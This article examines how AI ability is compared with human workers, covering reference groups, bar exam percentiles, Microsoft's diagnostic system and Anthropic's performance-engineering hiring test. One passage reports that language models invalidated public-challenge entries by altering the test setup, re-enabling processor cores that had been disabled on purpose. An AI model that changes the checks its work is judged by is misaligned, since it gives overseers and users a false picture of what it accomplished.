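# Forecasting AI progress by comparing AI with junior engineers and other human professionals

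## How an AI is ranked against human workers

AI companies, evaluators and forecasters often describe an AI system's ability by naming the kind of human worker it matches, such as an intern, a newly hired engineer or the best programmer in the company. Some of these comparisons describe what a system can do today. Others are milestones that forecasters try to date, such as an AI being able to do the work of a median engineer.

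Two people in the software industry could both accept the claim that a new model is as good as a junior engineering hire and still have quite different systems in mind. The claim leaves out which people count as junior hires, which tasks the model and the people did, under what conditions (how much time, which tools, how many attempts), who judged the results, and how much the result would change if someone repeated the comparison.

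### Which people

The reference group is the set of people against whom an evaluator ranks the AI. Once the group is fixed, the AI's rank in it is a percentile:

P(x) = F(x)

Here x is the AI's score and F(x) is the share of the reference group that scores below x. An AI at the 90th percentile outscores 90% of the group. F depends only on the reference group, so the same score can fall at different percentiles in different groups.

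An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose that a company gives all its applicants the same programming test, that their scores follow a normal curve, and that the company hires the top 5%. The cutoff for a job then lies about 1.645 standard deviations above the applicants' average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread). An AI takes the test and lands 1.75 standard deviations above that average, which puts it ahead of 96% of applicants. But the hires all come from the top 5%, and the AI beats only those who sit between the cutoff and its own score:

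(0.960 − 0.950) / 0.050 = 0.20

If a company hires roughly the top 5% of its applicants by score, an AI that outscores 96% of applicants outscores only about 20% of hires. The company could truthfully report either figure. If a less selective employer hired the top 20% of the same applicants, the AI would outscore 80% of its hires, because (0.960 − 0.800) / 0.200 = 0.80.

Companies also consider interviews and references, so they hire some people who did worse on the test. The AI's true rank among hires would therefore probably fall between 20% and 96%. As long as better scores improve an applicant's chances even slightly, the AI will rank lower among hires than among applicants.

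Companies rank engineers by grade on a job ladder, which commonly runs from intern through entry-level, mid-level and senior to staff. An intern works for a few months under supervision. An entry-level engineer gets well-defined pieces of work, which a colleague then checks, while a mid-level engineer can usually take a feature from description to release alone. Senior engineers decide how to build something when the request is vague, and staff engineers settle technical questions that affect several teams. At each higher grade, the main change is that the company leaves larger and vaguer problems to one person. Speed at writing correct code matters less, which makes the ladder an awkward measure of AI, because a system can write code faster than any staff engineer and still need as much supervision as an intern.

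Grades also differ between employers. Each company defines its own to suit its size and pay scales, and a start-up may give the title "senior" to someone a large firm would hire at mid-level. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has surveyed staff on whether Claude could replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, a grade it calls L4. At a company whose numbering starts lower, an L4 has already been promoted. "Junior" also covers both a new hire on their first day and the same person a year later, who by then has context, meaning knowledge of the company's code, people and priorities that comes only from working there.

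### A test, a task and a job

An AI matches an engineer on a test if it scores as well on the same questions. Matching the engineer on a task is harder because the AI must produce real work, such as a bug fix, that the employer would accept from the engineer. To match the engineer in the whole job, it must produce such work for months, work out for itself what needs doing, and deal with colleagues who change their minds. An AI that could take over the job without any change to the job would be a drop-in replacement.

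Employers rely on tests because, among people, a good result tends to go with other abilities that the test doesn't measure. The psychologist Phillip Ackerman, writing for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), argues that intellectual ability tests are used for prediction and, except in narrow cases such as mental arithmetic, do not directly measure the skills a particular task needs. The predictions are based on experience with human test takers. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* warns that such tests can mislead when applied to AI, because their designers built them to distinguish between people or to judge a person's fitness for a task. An applicant who solves a hard programming puzzle can almost certainly also remember what a colleague asked for yesterday, so interviewers don't check for that ability, but somebody has to check whether an AI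 has it.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed an "employment test" to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human. As he restated it in his history of the field (Nilsson 2010), programs pass the employment test if they can perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress toward human-level AI. He meant all kinds of paid work. His sample of occupations, which appears in the extract from the 2005 article in the Foresight Institute's *robo habilis*, includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher and marriage counselor. He took the sample from a list of more than 1,500 occupations, according to the slides for his lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (Nilsson 2008). To colleagues who might find the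 test far too difficult, he replied that humans do all of those jobs.

Under Nilsson's standard, a machine only has to do a job "acceptably". A dishwashing machine has to get the dishes clean enough, but it doesn't have to beat any particular share of human dishwashers. Nilsson therefore didn't have to choose a reference group, but somebody still has to decide what is acceptable in each of 1,500 occupations.

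Nilsson also softened the proposal in the same article. According to MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013), he decided that it would be enough to test whether people *could* automate a job, whether or not they had done so, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. It suggested listing economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's license. MIRI admitted that this was a little unfair, since probably no single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. A more serious problem is that exams for people bring back the gap that Ackerman describes. A license shows that a human driver is probably fit for the road because the examiner can take so much else about that driver for granted.

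### Percentiles of skilled adults

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a scale on percentiles. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI*, set out stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean roughly an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Each level above zero has a minimum performance:

| Level | Name | Minimum performance |
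|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2 | Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4 | Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than all humans |

"Skilled" here means that a person has the skill in question, so the reference group is much wider than a profession. For writing in English, it is adults who are literate and fluent in English. Adults who can program include students and hobbyists, so an AI at their median could rank well below the median engineer at a selective company, just as the AI in the invented example ranked much lower among hires than among applicants.

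The scale also measures breadth. A system can be Competent at one narrow task, but to be a "Competent AGI" it must reach the median on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals were Competent at short essays and simple coding but Emerging overall, because they were only Emerging at most other tasks. They did not settle which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass. They expected the share to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are also better at some tasks than others.

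"Levels of AGI" defines Expert as at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults, but it does not use that reference group consistently. It rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. Most people cannot draw well, so this comparison gives no evidence that DALL-E 2 had reached the 90th percentile of adults who can.

Later proposals chose other comparison groups. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) comes from DeepMind, as does *Levels of AGI* (2023), and the two papers share three authors. However, the newer paper compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, which suits its purpose of profiling broad faculties such as memory and reasoning. A "50th percentile" in the 2026 paper therefore does not mean the same thing as one in the 2023 paper. *A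 Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a "well-educated adult" for comparison. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes the broadest group, the population of the whole world, with language models estimating how people outside the available samples would have scored. This might put many benchmarks on one common scale, but the group is too broad for a forecast about jobs, because employers do not choose between an AI and a randomly selected person.

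### Conditions, judges and error

Test conditions can decide whether an AI ranks above human workers, even when everyone agrees on which people and tasks to compare. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 960 questions about pictures to human participants under four sets of conditions, and to 20 AI models. People answered 66.9% correctly when they saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterwards. They answered 81.0% correctly when they read the question first and looked for as long as they liked. Thirteen of the 20 models beat people in the first condition and six in the second, with no change to any model. Few readers of a benchmark could spot such an effect, because reports often leave out the necessary information. Of 101 reports on benchmarks of this kind, Kang and colleagues found that 52 gave no human baseline, meaning no measured performance of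 people on the same tasks, and only one stated a time limit for its human participants.

The size of the effect may not carry over from looking at pictures to engineering, but engineering tests involve the same sort of choice about time, in hours instead of milliseconds. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, uses time as its scale. Its "time horizon" is the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person.

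Burnell and colleagues want people and AI to have the same instructions, response format and access to tools. Morris and colleagues left open whether people should have AI tools during the comparison, and thought the answer might depend on the task. They would judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough by comparing it with a driver who has modern safety aids, because that is the driver it would replace. By the same reasoning, an AI engineer in 2026 should be compared with a junior hire who has an AI coding assistant, which is a much higher standard than the same person working alone.

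A computer can check whether a program gives the right output, but whether a colleague would want to maintain it for the next three years is a matter of opinion. Morris and colleagues suspected that open-ended tasks resemble real work more closely than traditional AI tests do, and noted that such tasks might need qualitative evaluation. When they do, it matters a good deal whether the evaluators are outsiders who do not know which work came from the AI, or employees of the company that built it.

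Measurement error distorts an AI's percentile most when the people in the reference group have similar scores. In the invented example, shifting the AI's score by up to a tenth of a standard deviation in either direction places it between the 95th and 97th percentiles of applicants, but anywhere from the 1st to the 36th percentile of hires at the company that takes the top 5%. An error of that size is easy to make. An AI's results can vary wildly when it repeats the same task, as Burnell and colleagues point out, and a small human sample adds further error. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of what AI models can do in chemistry and biology, therefore asks developers to state how many people took part, how uncertain the human result is, and any important differences between the human test and the AI's.

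### Why forecasters use the comparison anyway

Comparing an AI with a new hire is appealing because most people who have worked in an office can picture one, while a benchmark score of 71% means little to anyone who has not read the questions. The essay *Beyond the Turing Test* says that people now want to know whether an AI can "hold down a job".

A company knows roughly what a junior engineer costs and what it gets in return, so a forecaster who can predict when an equivalent AI will arrive can also estimate the effects on hiring, wages, or the pace of research at a company that can run thousands of copies. Nilsson expected researchers to keep pursuing human-level AI partly because employers would want to replace more expensive humans with AI systems. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) quotes Nilsson's view that real human-level AI would imply that most of the tasks people do for pay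 could be automated.

That estimate depends on the AI matching the junior engineer across the whole job, and even then law, custom and cost can keep a capable system out of use for years. Morris and colleagues left deployment out of their definition for similar reasons. If the AI has only tied with the junior engineer on the hiring test, the forecaster has some reason to expect faster work on tasks that resemble the test, but can't yet estimate how many junior engineers the company will hire next year.

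## Ranking AI among lawyers and doctors: who is in the comparison group

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". Almost every American lawyer has had to pass a bar exam, and press reports soon presented the figure as a comparison between AI and lawyers. GPT-4 is now far behind current models, but the claim is still a useful historical example because *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) ranked the same score against several other groups of people.

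### GPT-4 and the bar exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many states use, is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4 reportedly scored 298, with 158 on the multiple choice and 140 on the essays. That is 28 points above the most common pass mark of 270.

The percentile is harder to trace. The organization that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. In a footnote, the team that ran the simulated exam mentioned a percentile chart from a recent exam. Martínez found that an Illinois chart for February 2019 fits the claim, since it puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most February candidates have already failed the July exam. In Illinois the median score was about 264 in February and about 282 in July.

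Martínez therefore also looked up GPT-4's score in a July chart. He estimated the spread of first-time takers' scores using a normal curve around their average of 287.6, then removed everyone below 270 to leave only those who passed.

| Reference group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers, Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July takers, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
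| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time takers who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Of every 100 first-time takers, about 31 fail. GPT-4 outscored 62 of the 100, but those 62 include all 31 who failed, so it outscored only 31 of the 69 who passed:

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 0.45

The abstract of Martínez's paper puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile instead of the 45th. In his conversion chart, the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300, and the 45th fits GPT-4's actual score of 298.

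The drop is smaller than the one between a selective company's applicants and its hires, because most first-time takers pass the bar exam. On the essays, GPT-4 outscored 42 of every 100 first-time takers, but about 31 of those 42 did not meet the passing standard. It therefore beat few future lawyers.

The right row depends on the claim. In a talk quoted by Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez generally preferred comparing GPT-4 with first-time takers, but chose those who pass if the percentile is meant to compare it with actual lawyers. Even people who passed are an imperfect stand-in for practicing lawyers. Scoring above the pass mark brings little professional benefit, so some candidates presumably stop studying once they expect to pass. The exam is also closed-book for people, while GPT-4 was trained on a huge amount of text. GPT-4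 ranked lowest on the essays, which Martínez considers closer to a lawyer's daily work than the multiple-choice questions.

There was also some doubt about the score, because it depended on the prompt. When Martínez repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 answered 75.6% of the questions correctly, almost exactly the original result. But the model scored about 150 on this half of the exam when simply asked to answer the question, and about 164 when given detailed instructions and worked examples. That increase took it from the 70th to the 95th percentile of July takers, and from the 48th to the 82nd percentile of those who passed.

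The essay score is less reliable. The graders were lawyers, but they did not report using an official rubric or being trained to grade bar exams, and at first they knew they were grading GPT-4. Martínez calculates that if they graded nine points too generously, the essays would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time takers and below the 5th percentile of licensed lawyers. GPT-4 would still have passed the exam with the lower score.

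The reference group also affects how fast AI seems to improve. OpenAI's bar exam results rose from about the 10th percentile for GPT-3.5 to about the 90th for GPT-4. Martínez estimates a rise from the 2nd to the 62nd percentile among first-time takers, and from the 0th to the 45th among those who passed. Somebody who compared AI only with people who passed would see no progress until a model scored 270, and then see it overtake almost half the group within the next 30 points. Any highly selective reference group, such as the engineers at a leading AI company, is likely to produce a similar pattern.

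### Microsoft's diagnostic system and general physicians

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) accompanied a more recent paper comparing AI with doctors, published in *Science* on October 22, 2026. The paper tests MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model acts as a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis 83% of the time, while physicians found it 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

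The test comes from an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025). The doctor or AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient and then asks questions or orders medical tests. A language model with the full case file provides only the information requested. Another language model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and accepts it if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

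In that earlier version, the human baseline came from 21 physicians in the United States and Britain, with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. Microsoft told them not to use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because they could have found the answers to the original cases online. The physicians spent an average of 11.8 minutes on each case and diagnosed 19.9% correctly. The best physician diagnosed 41% correctly.

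The 36% in the *Science* comparison belongs to physicians who could use textbooks and web search, while general physicians without reference materials scored 22%, according to a Korean news report, Park (2026), *"Better than a doctor": Microsoft unveils medical diagnosis tool MAI-DxO*. Both groups were the same kind of doctor working on the same kind of case, yet the AI is about 3.7 times as accurate as the physicians without references and 2.3 times as accurate as those with them. Park's article leads with the larger ratio, while Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) uses "more than twice as accurate". Doctors can look things up at work, so 36% is the better baseline for most claims about medical practice.

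Sizov (2026) notes in a Ukrainian article, *Microsoft says its AI outperforms doctors' diagnoses in complex cases*, that the physicians in the comparison were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. In an example from Nori and colleagues, a primary care doctor first suspects a complicated cancer and refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. The generalists in the study had to do both jobs. Nori and colleagues ask whether researchers should compare such an AI system with individual physicians or with a whole hospital team.

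The study gives no figure for specialists, so we don't yet know whether MAI-DxO is better than they are. A fairer test would send each case to the kind of specialist who would normally receive it, or to a team, rather than give one specialist the whole set, because a cardiologist may be no better than a family doctor at diagnosing a rare infection. Such a team might do very well, since somebody had to work out the right diagnosis in each of these cases before the journal could publish it.

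The AI worked as a "panel" while the doctors worked alone, but the panel explains little of the gap between them. Sizov reports that GPT-5, with a short prompt and no panel, got 78.9% of the hard cases right, about four percentage points less than within MAI-DxO. On the emergency cases the panel made hardly any difference.

For a remote clinic with no specialists, a generalist with reference books is roughly the right comparison, and the AI's lead is large. The same result is much less relevant to a major hospital, which would not leave a generalist to solve these cases alone. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, and there the lead shrinks from 47 percentage points to 33. Those cases were simulated too, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the study did not establish how patients would fare. Nori and colleagues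 also note that none of the patients in the journal cases is healthy, so the test cannot measure how often the AI finds a disease in someone who has none.

### Proposals for better human baselines

Romero and colleagues, who proposed the worldwide human scale, cite Wei and colleagues (2025) on common faults in human baselines. Researchers often use small samples or convenience samples (people who were easy to recruit), give people and AI models different questions, and leave out any measure of uncertainty.

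If OpenAI had named the chart behind its bar exam percentile, readers could have seen at once which candidates it covered. A larger sample would not have corrected the misleading rank. In 2021, 710 people took the February exam in Illinois, which is plenty for a percentile, and ten times as many February candidates would have given much the same result. Similarly, Microsoft could recruit 2,000 general physicians instead of 21 and get a very precise average, but that average would still not show how specialists perform.

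Romero and colleagues designed their worldwide scale to avoid dependence on any one sample. They start with questions from school tests and reasoning tests for which they have human results. A language model rates what each question demands on 18 dimensions, which cover capabilities such as attention and quantitative reasoning as well as kinds of knowledge. A language model also reads a description of the people who took the test and the share who answered correctly. It then estimates what share of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for differences in age, schooling, language and health. That share, p, gives the question's level of difficulty:

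L = −log_B(p)

If the base B is 10, a question that 10% of the world's population can answer is at level 1. The share falls to 1% at level 2 and 0.1% at level 3. Romero and colleagues adjust B separately for each dimension so that the same level is comparable across dimensions. An AI's results on the questions then give a profile across the 18 dimensions, which can reveal uneven skills that a single "human-level" score would hide.

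In principle, this would solve the problem of differences between February and July candidates. The February candidates would answer fewer questions correctly, but a language model that corrected properly for who they were would assign each question the same level from either group's results.

The scale is much less useful for ranking an AI within a profession. Suppose one person in 1,000 worldwide practices some profession and nobody else can answer its technical questions. With a base of 10, a question that 90% of the professionals can answer is at level 3.05, and one that only half can answer is at 3.30. If the language model's estimate of p is wrong by a factor of two, the level moves by 0.30, more than the difference between those two questions. Errors of that size seem quite possible, because much of the human data comes from tests of schoolchildren. Converting a level into a percentile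 of lawyers would still require knowing how lawyers do on the questions.

Burnell and colleagues would instead give a representative sample of adults the same tests as the AI, and assign the AI a percentile for each of ten faculties. This should show how an AI compares with educated adults in general more reliably than a convenience sample would. But a representative sample contains few members of any one profession. If one adult in 200 is a lawyer, a sample of 1,000 will include about five, and an AI could outscore 99% of the sample on legal questions while scoring below all five lawyers. Burnell and colleagues also warn that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability, so a result at the 99th percentile needs further scrutiny.

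They also want developers to test any system they deploy on the work it will do, since cognitive tests cannot replace such testing. Microsoft plans a study of this kind at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to Sizov, patients will receive their usual care, including triage and specialist consultations, and those who consent will also interact with MAI-DxO. Microsoft and its partners will compare the system's recommendations with those of the doctors, who this time will include the specialists the hospital would normally call in.

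## Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers

Anthropic's hiring test for performance engineers allows a closer comparison between AI and employees than the bar exam does, because the people who took it were applying for the job and the test was a work sample, a small piece of the job itself. Performance engineers make programs run faster on the chips used to train and run AI models. In late 2023 Anthropic did not have enough of them for the chips it was adding, so Tristan Hume, a lead on the team, spent two weeks designing a take-home test. More than 1,000 people had completed it by January 2026, when Hume described in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* how successive Claude models had caught up with them.

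### The program and the score

Candidates receive a working but slow program for an imaginary chip that an ordinary computer simulates. They rewrite the program to do the same calculation in fewer clock cycles, the chip's basic time steps. Their score is the number of cycles the program takes, so lower is better.

*I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* (2026), a blog post, explains the calculation. The program moves each of 256 numbers 16 steps down a branching tree of stored values. At each step it combines the number with the value stored there and scrambles the result, then goes left if the result is even and right if it is odd. In one cycle the chip can do 12 operations on single numbers, 6 on groups of eight numbers and 2 reads from memory, among other things, as long as none depends on another's result. The slow program does one operation at a time and takes 147,734 cycles.

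The obvious improvements soon run into a limit on memory. Each of the 256 numbers needs a stored value at each of the 16 steps, and the chip can read only two values per cycle:

256 × 16 / 2 = 2,048 cycles

To go faster than that, a program has to avoid some of the reads. Near the top of the tree, each number needs one of only a few stored values, so the program can read those values once, keep them and choose among them. According to Hume, most people decide they cannot get past the memory limit.

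### How Claude caught up with the candidates

The test originally had a four-hour limit. By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which produced a faster program than almost all candidates had managed in four hours.

The test remained useful because it could still distinguish Opus 4 from the strongest candidates, whom Anthropic wanted to hire. Hume found the point at which Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the start of a second version. According to the notes published with the test's code (Anthropic, 2026), the new starting program took 18,532 cycles, which made it about eight times faster than the original one.

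Hume also cut the time limit from four hours to two, though this was because four-hour tests were hard to schedule and were delaying hiring by weeks. The change may have hurt people more than Claude. Candidates typically spend half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem. If the reading takes an hour under either limit, the change cut the time for improving the program from three hours to one. The second version's cleaner starting code presumably saved some reading, but candidates probably still lost more than half of their time for improving the program.

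The second version lasted several months. Hume then watched an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 work on it in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 reached Anthropic's pass mark in under an hour and stopped because it wrongly concluded that memory speed ruled out further progress. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found a way around the memory limit, and by the end of the two hours it had matched the best score any candidate had achieved in that time.

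| Who or what | Conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program | Public version | 147,734 |
| Starting program | Two-hour test | 18,532 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Many hours, in Anthropic's test harness | 2,164 |
| Best candidate | Two hours, with help from Claude 4 | about 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Casual session in Claude Code | 1,790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Two hours, in the harness | 1,579 |
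| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.5 hours, in the harness | 1,487 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Many hours, in an improved harness | 1,363 |
| Best person | No time limit | undisclosed, "substantially better" than 1,363 |

The harness is software that lets a model use much more computing power on a problem than it would in an ordinary session. Anthropic has not published the distribution of candidates' scores, so nobody outside the company can turn these cycle counts into percentiles.

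### Two accounts of the same result

Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, makes a stronger claim than Hume does. It says that within the two-hour limit the model "scored higher than any human candidate ever". According to a footnote, this result came from a method that selects among several attempts. Used in Claude Code without a time limit, the model only matched the best candidate.

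Hume's table of scores fits both statements fairly well. The winning result is probably the 1,579 cycles from the harness, and the tie is probably the 1,790 from the casual session. But the footnote describes the tie as having no time limit, while Hume says it took two hours. The announcement also omits Hume's hint about the achievable score. Candidates did not get that hint, and without it the session might well have ended with a pass but not a tie for first place.

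Several attempts can make a large difference. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of beating the best candidate each time it tries. If it makes ten independent attempts and keeps the best, its chance of winning is:

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 = 0.89

A candidate submits one program after one two-hour sitting, whereas an AI can make several attempts. An employer could reasonably ignore the number of attempts when a simulator scores each one automatically, as in this test. But if an AI produced ten designs for a new system, someone would have to read them all to choose one.

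"Any human candidate ever" also includes only those who took the second, two-hour version of the test. Most of the 1,000 or so candidates took the four-hour version, and Anthropic does not say how many took the shorter one.

### More time

With no time limit, people were still ahead in January 2026. Many candidates had kept working past the four-hour limit because they were enjoying themselves, and the strongest of them wrote small compilers, programs that arrange the instructions automatically. The best human result fell from about 1,790 cycles in two hours to well below 1,363, an improvement of more than 24%. Opus 4.5 improved by 6% when its time in the harness rose from 2 hours to 11.5, and by 14% with the improved harness and many hours. The human figures are the best results from a large group and need not belong to the same person, so they overstate how much a typical engineer would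 gain from extra time. Even so, whether Opus 4.5 or the best human did better depended on how much time they had.

Hume originally chose four hours partly because engineers rarely face deadlines of less than an hour, and even four hours is shorter than most of their real tasks. If a program will run on thousands of chips for months, a company can easily justify a week of an engineer's time to make it faster. Going from 1,790 cycles to 1,363 would free nearly a quarter of the chips' time. The unlimited contest is the better guide to that kind of work, while the two-hour result matters more when someone needs a decent program within a few hours.

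Anthropic released the original test to the public in January 2026 and invited anyone who got below 1,487 cycles to write in. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* describes a solution that reached 1,218 cycles within weeks of the release. *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge* reports another entrant's score of 1,158 cycles, achieved with some help from language models, which ranked only 32nd on a public leaderboard.

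Newer models have since closed much or all of the gap. Paradigm, an investment firm that now hosts a leaderboard for the test, lists results from several of them in *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 cycles in three hours. Opus 4.5 had needed many hours and an improved harness to reach about the same count. GLM 5.2, a Chinese model, reached 1,990 cycles in three hours and 1,404 in 48 hours. Claude Fable 5 reached 999 cycles in a single four-hour run.

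These are single runs, and Fable 5 may have learned some published methods in training. By February 2026, the blog post *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* had explained how to get below 1,000 cycles, and other entrants had published their methods in detail. Fable 5's score of 999 cycles is therefore weaker evidence of how it would handle a new problem than Opus 4.5's scores were. Still, forecasters should no longer assume that people win this test when they have unlimited time. It is unclear whether Fable 5 has beaten the best person, because Anthropic has kept that person's score secret.

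The memory limit is visible in the scores of weaker systems. Opus 4 ended at 2,164 cycles after many hours. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revised its own best programs and reached 2,160 in about half an hour for $3, then barely improved in two more hours. Both stalled just above 2,048, which suggests that neither had found a good way to avoid the reads. Hume had wanted to avoid problems that depend on a single insight, but the second version seems to have depended heavily on one for AI.

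### Why the test predicts performance in people

Hume judges that the test worked well for hiring. One early candidate scored far above everyone else, and soon after joining he found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from undergraduate study, and Anthropic would have had little other evidence of their ability. These hires are good practical evidence for the test, but Hume doesn't report how well scores correlated with later performance, and Anthropic couldn't see how the candidates it rejected would have done.

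An employer who did have such a correlation could use it to predict how well a candidate would do the job:

J = r × z

Here z is the candidate's test score and J is the candidate's expected job performance, both in standard deviations above the average candidate, and r is the correlation between test scores and job performance. If r is 0.5, a candidate who scores two standard deviations above average on the test should on average perform one standard deviation above average on the job.

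The formula works because, as with other hiring tests, r reflects how skills go together in people. An AI acquired its skills in another way, so its r may be quite different, and putting its score into the formula gives a number with no evidence to support it.

On the first day of the public challenge, every entry below 1,300 cycles was invalid, because in each case a language model had altered the tests to make the problem easier. In Anthropic's description of how this can happen, a model finds that the simulator has code for several processor cores and writes a program that uses them. When the program runs no faster, the model finds that the number of cores is set to one, mistakes this for a bug and changes it, although Anthropic had disabled the extra cores on purpose. People cheat on hiring tests too, but an employer can normally assume that an engineer skilled enough to write the multicore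 program also understands that the setting is part of the problem.

A model that does well on Anthropic's simulated chip can probably also do well on similar tasks with real chips. In one run in *KernelShift* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of work, Claude Opus 4.8 had to speed up a matrix multiplication on Apple's M4 chip. Its starting code ran at 0.4% of the speed of an existing optimized library. The first attempt did not compile and the next two gave wrong answers, but by its 29th step the model had reached about 94% of the library's speed. Kamahori, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026*, report winning a first, a second and a third place in a contest to write fast code for graphics chips, which drew 245 submissions. AI agents wrote all of their code.

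The test covers only part of a performance engineer's job. *Anthropics Compiler Challenge* calls it an "OK proxy" for a compiler engineer's work, but notes that it omits difficulties such as caches and instructions that take several cycles. The launch announcement says that the test does not cover collaboration, communication or instincts that develop over years. The job has also moved away from the test, as Hume writes that performance engineers at Anthropic now spend their time on hard debugging, system design, checking that systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. Those tasks are difficult to score objectively without a lot of time or shared context. Anthropic kept hiring performance engineers after Opus 4.5 passed the hiring test, and it has used surveys of its own staff to judge whether Claude could replace an entry-level hire.

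### Candidates who had help from Claude

Anthropic usually asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but it explicitly allowed AI on this one because engineers use it at work. Opus 4.5 matched the two-hour score of a strong candidate who had steered Claude 4 but relied on it heavily. This is more impressive than matching the same engineer working alone, but it is impossible to say how much more, because there is no score for that engineer without Claude.

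Letting candidates use AI also makes an AI's percentile hard to interpret over time. Suppose a model scores 1,790 cycles by itself, and every candidate can use it and submits whichever program is better, their own or the model's. Nobody then does worse than 1,790, so the model outscores nobody and sits at the 0th percentile. The same score might have put it near the 100th percentile among candidates who took the test before the model came out. A forecaster who tracked the percentile from year to year would see it rise with each new model and fall as candidates adopted that model, even if AI never got worse.

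Real candidates do not all use AI this well, since more than half of them scored below Claude 3.7 Sonnet even when they were allowed to use AI. In *From Junior to Senior*, Feng, Yun and Wang (2026) studied 20 software engineers and found that experienced ones kept control of coding agents by giving detailed instructions, while novices struggled, either relying on them too much or avoiding them. The sample is small, but the finding supports the idea that an AI-assisted score partly measures skill at directing AI.

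AI help can also change how people rank against each other. *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* is by someone who at first had no idea what the problem meant, but reached 1,474 cycles with a chatbot's help, just inside the recruiting threshold. *Auto-research with codex* is by an entrant in a contest on real graphics chips who had never done such work professionally. Using OpenAI's coding agent, the entrant finished one place behind a principal engineer at the chipmaker NVIDIA. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports that in an open machine learning contest the company used partly to find talent, participants' use of coding agents made it harder to score entries and to work out who deserved credit for them.

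### A less realistic test

After Opus 4.5, some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. Hume objected that a ban would be hard to enforce and that people should be able to show their worth using AI, as they do at work. Others suggested requiring candidates to do much better than Claude Code alone. But Claude works so fast that a person trying to steer it would always be catching up, and the best strategy might be just to watch.

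Hume tried a harder problem instead, based on one of the trickiest optimizations from the real job: rearranging data on a chip without causing delays. Opus 4.5 found a solution Hume hadn't thought of. Hume changed the problem to rule out that solution, but Opus 4.5 solved the new version too once it had more time to think. Engineers have struggled with this kind of problem on many types of chips, so the model had probably seen many relevant examples in training.

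The replacement test is a deliberately strange set of puzzles, inspired by Zachtronics' programming games, in which candidates write the shortest program they can with a tiny, awkward instruction set. The test provides no debugging tools, so candidates must decide whether to build their own. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and Hume's colleagues confirmed that people less familiar with the puzzles could still beat the model. Early scores correlated with the quality of candidates' past work, but Hume was sad to lose the realism of the original test, which had worked because it resembled the job. Hume now hopes to measure how people deal with something new.

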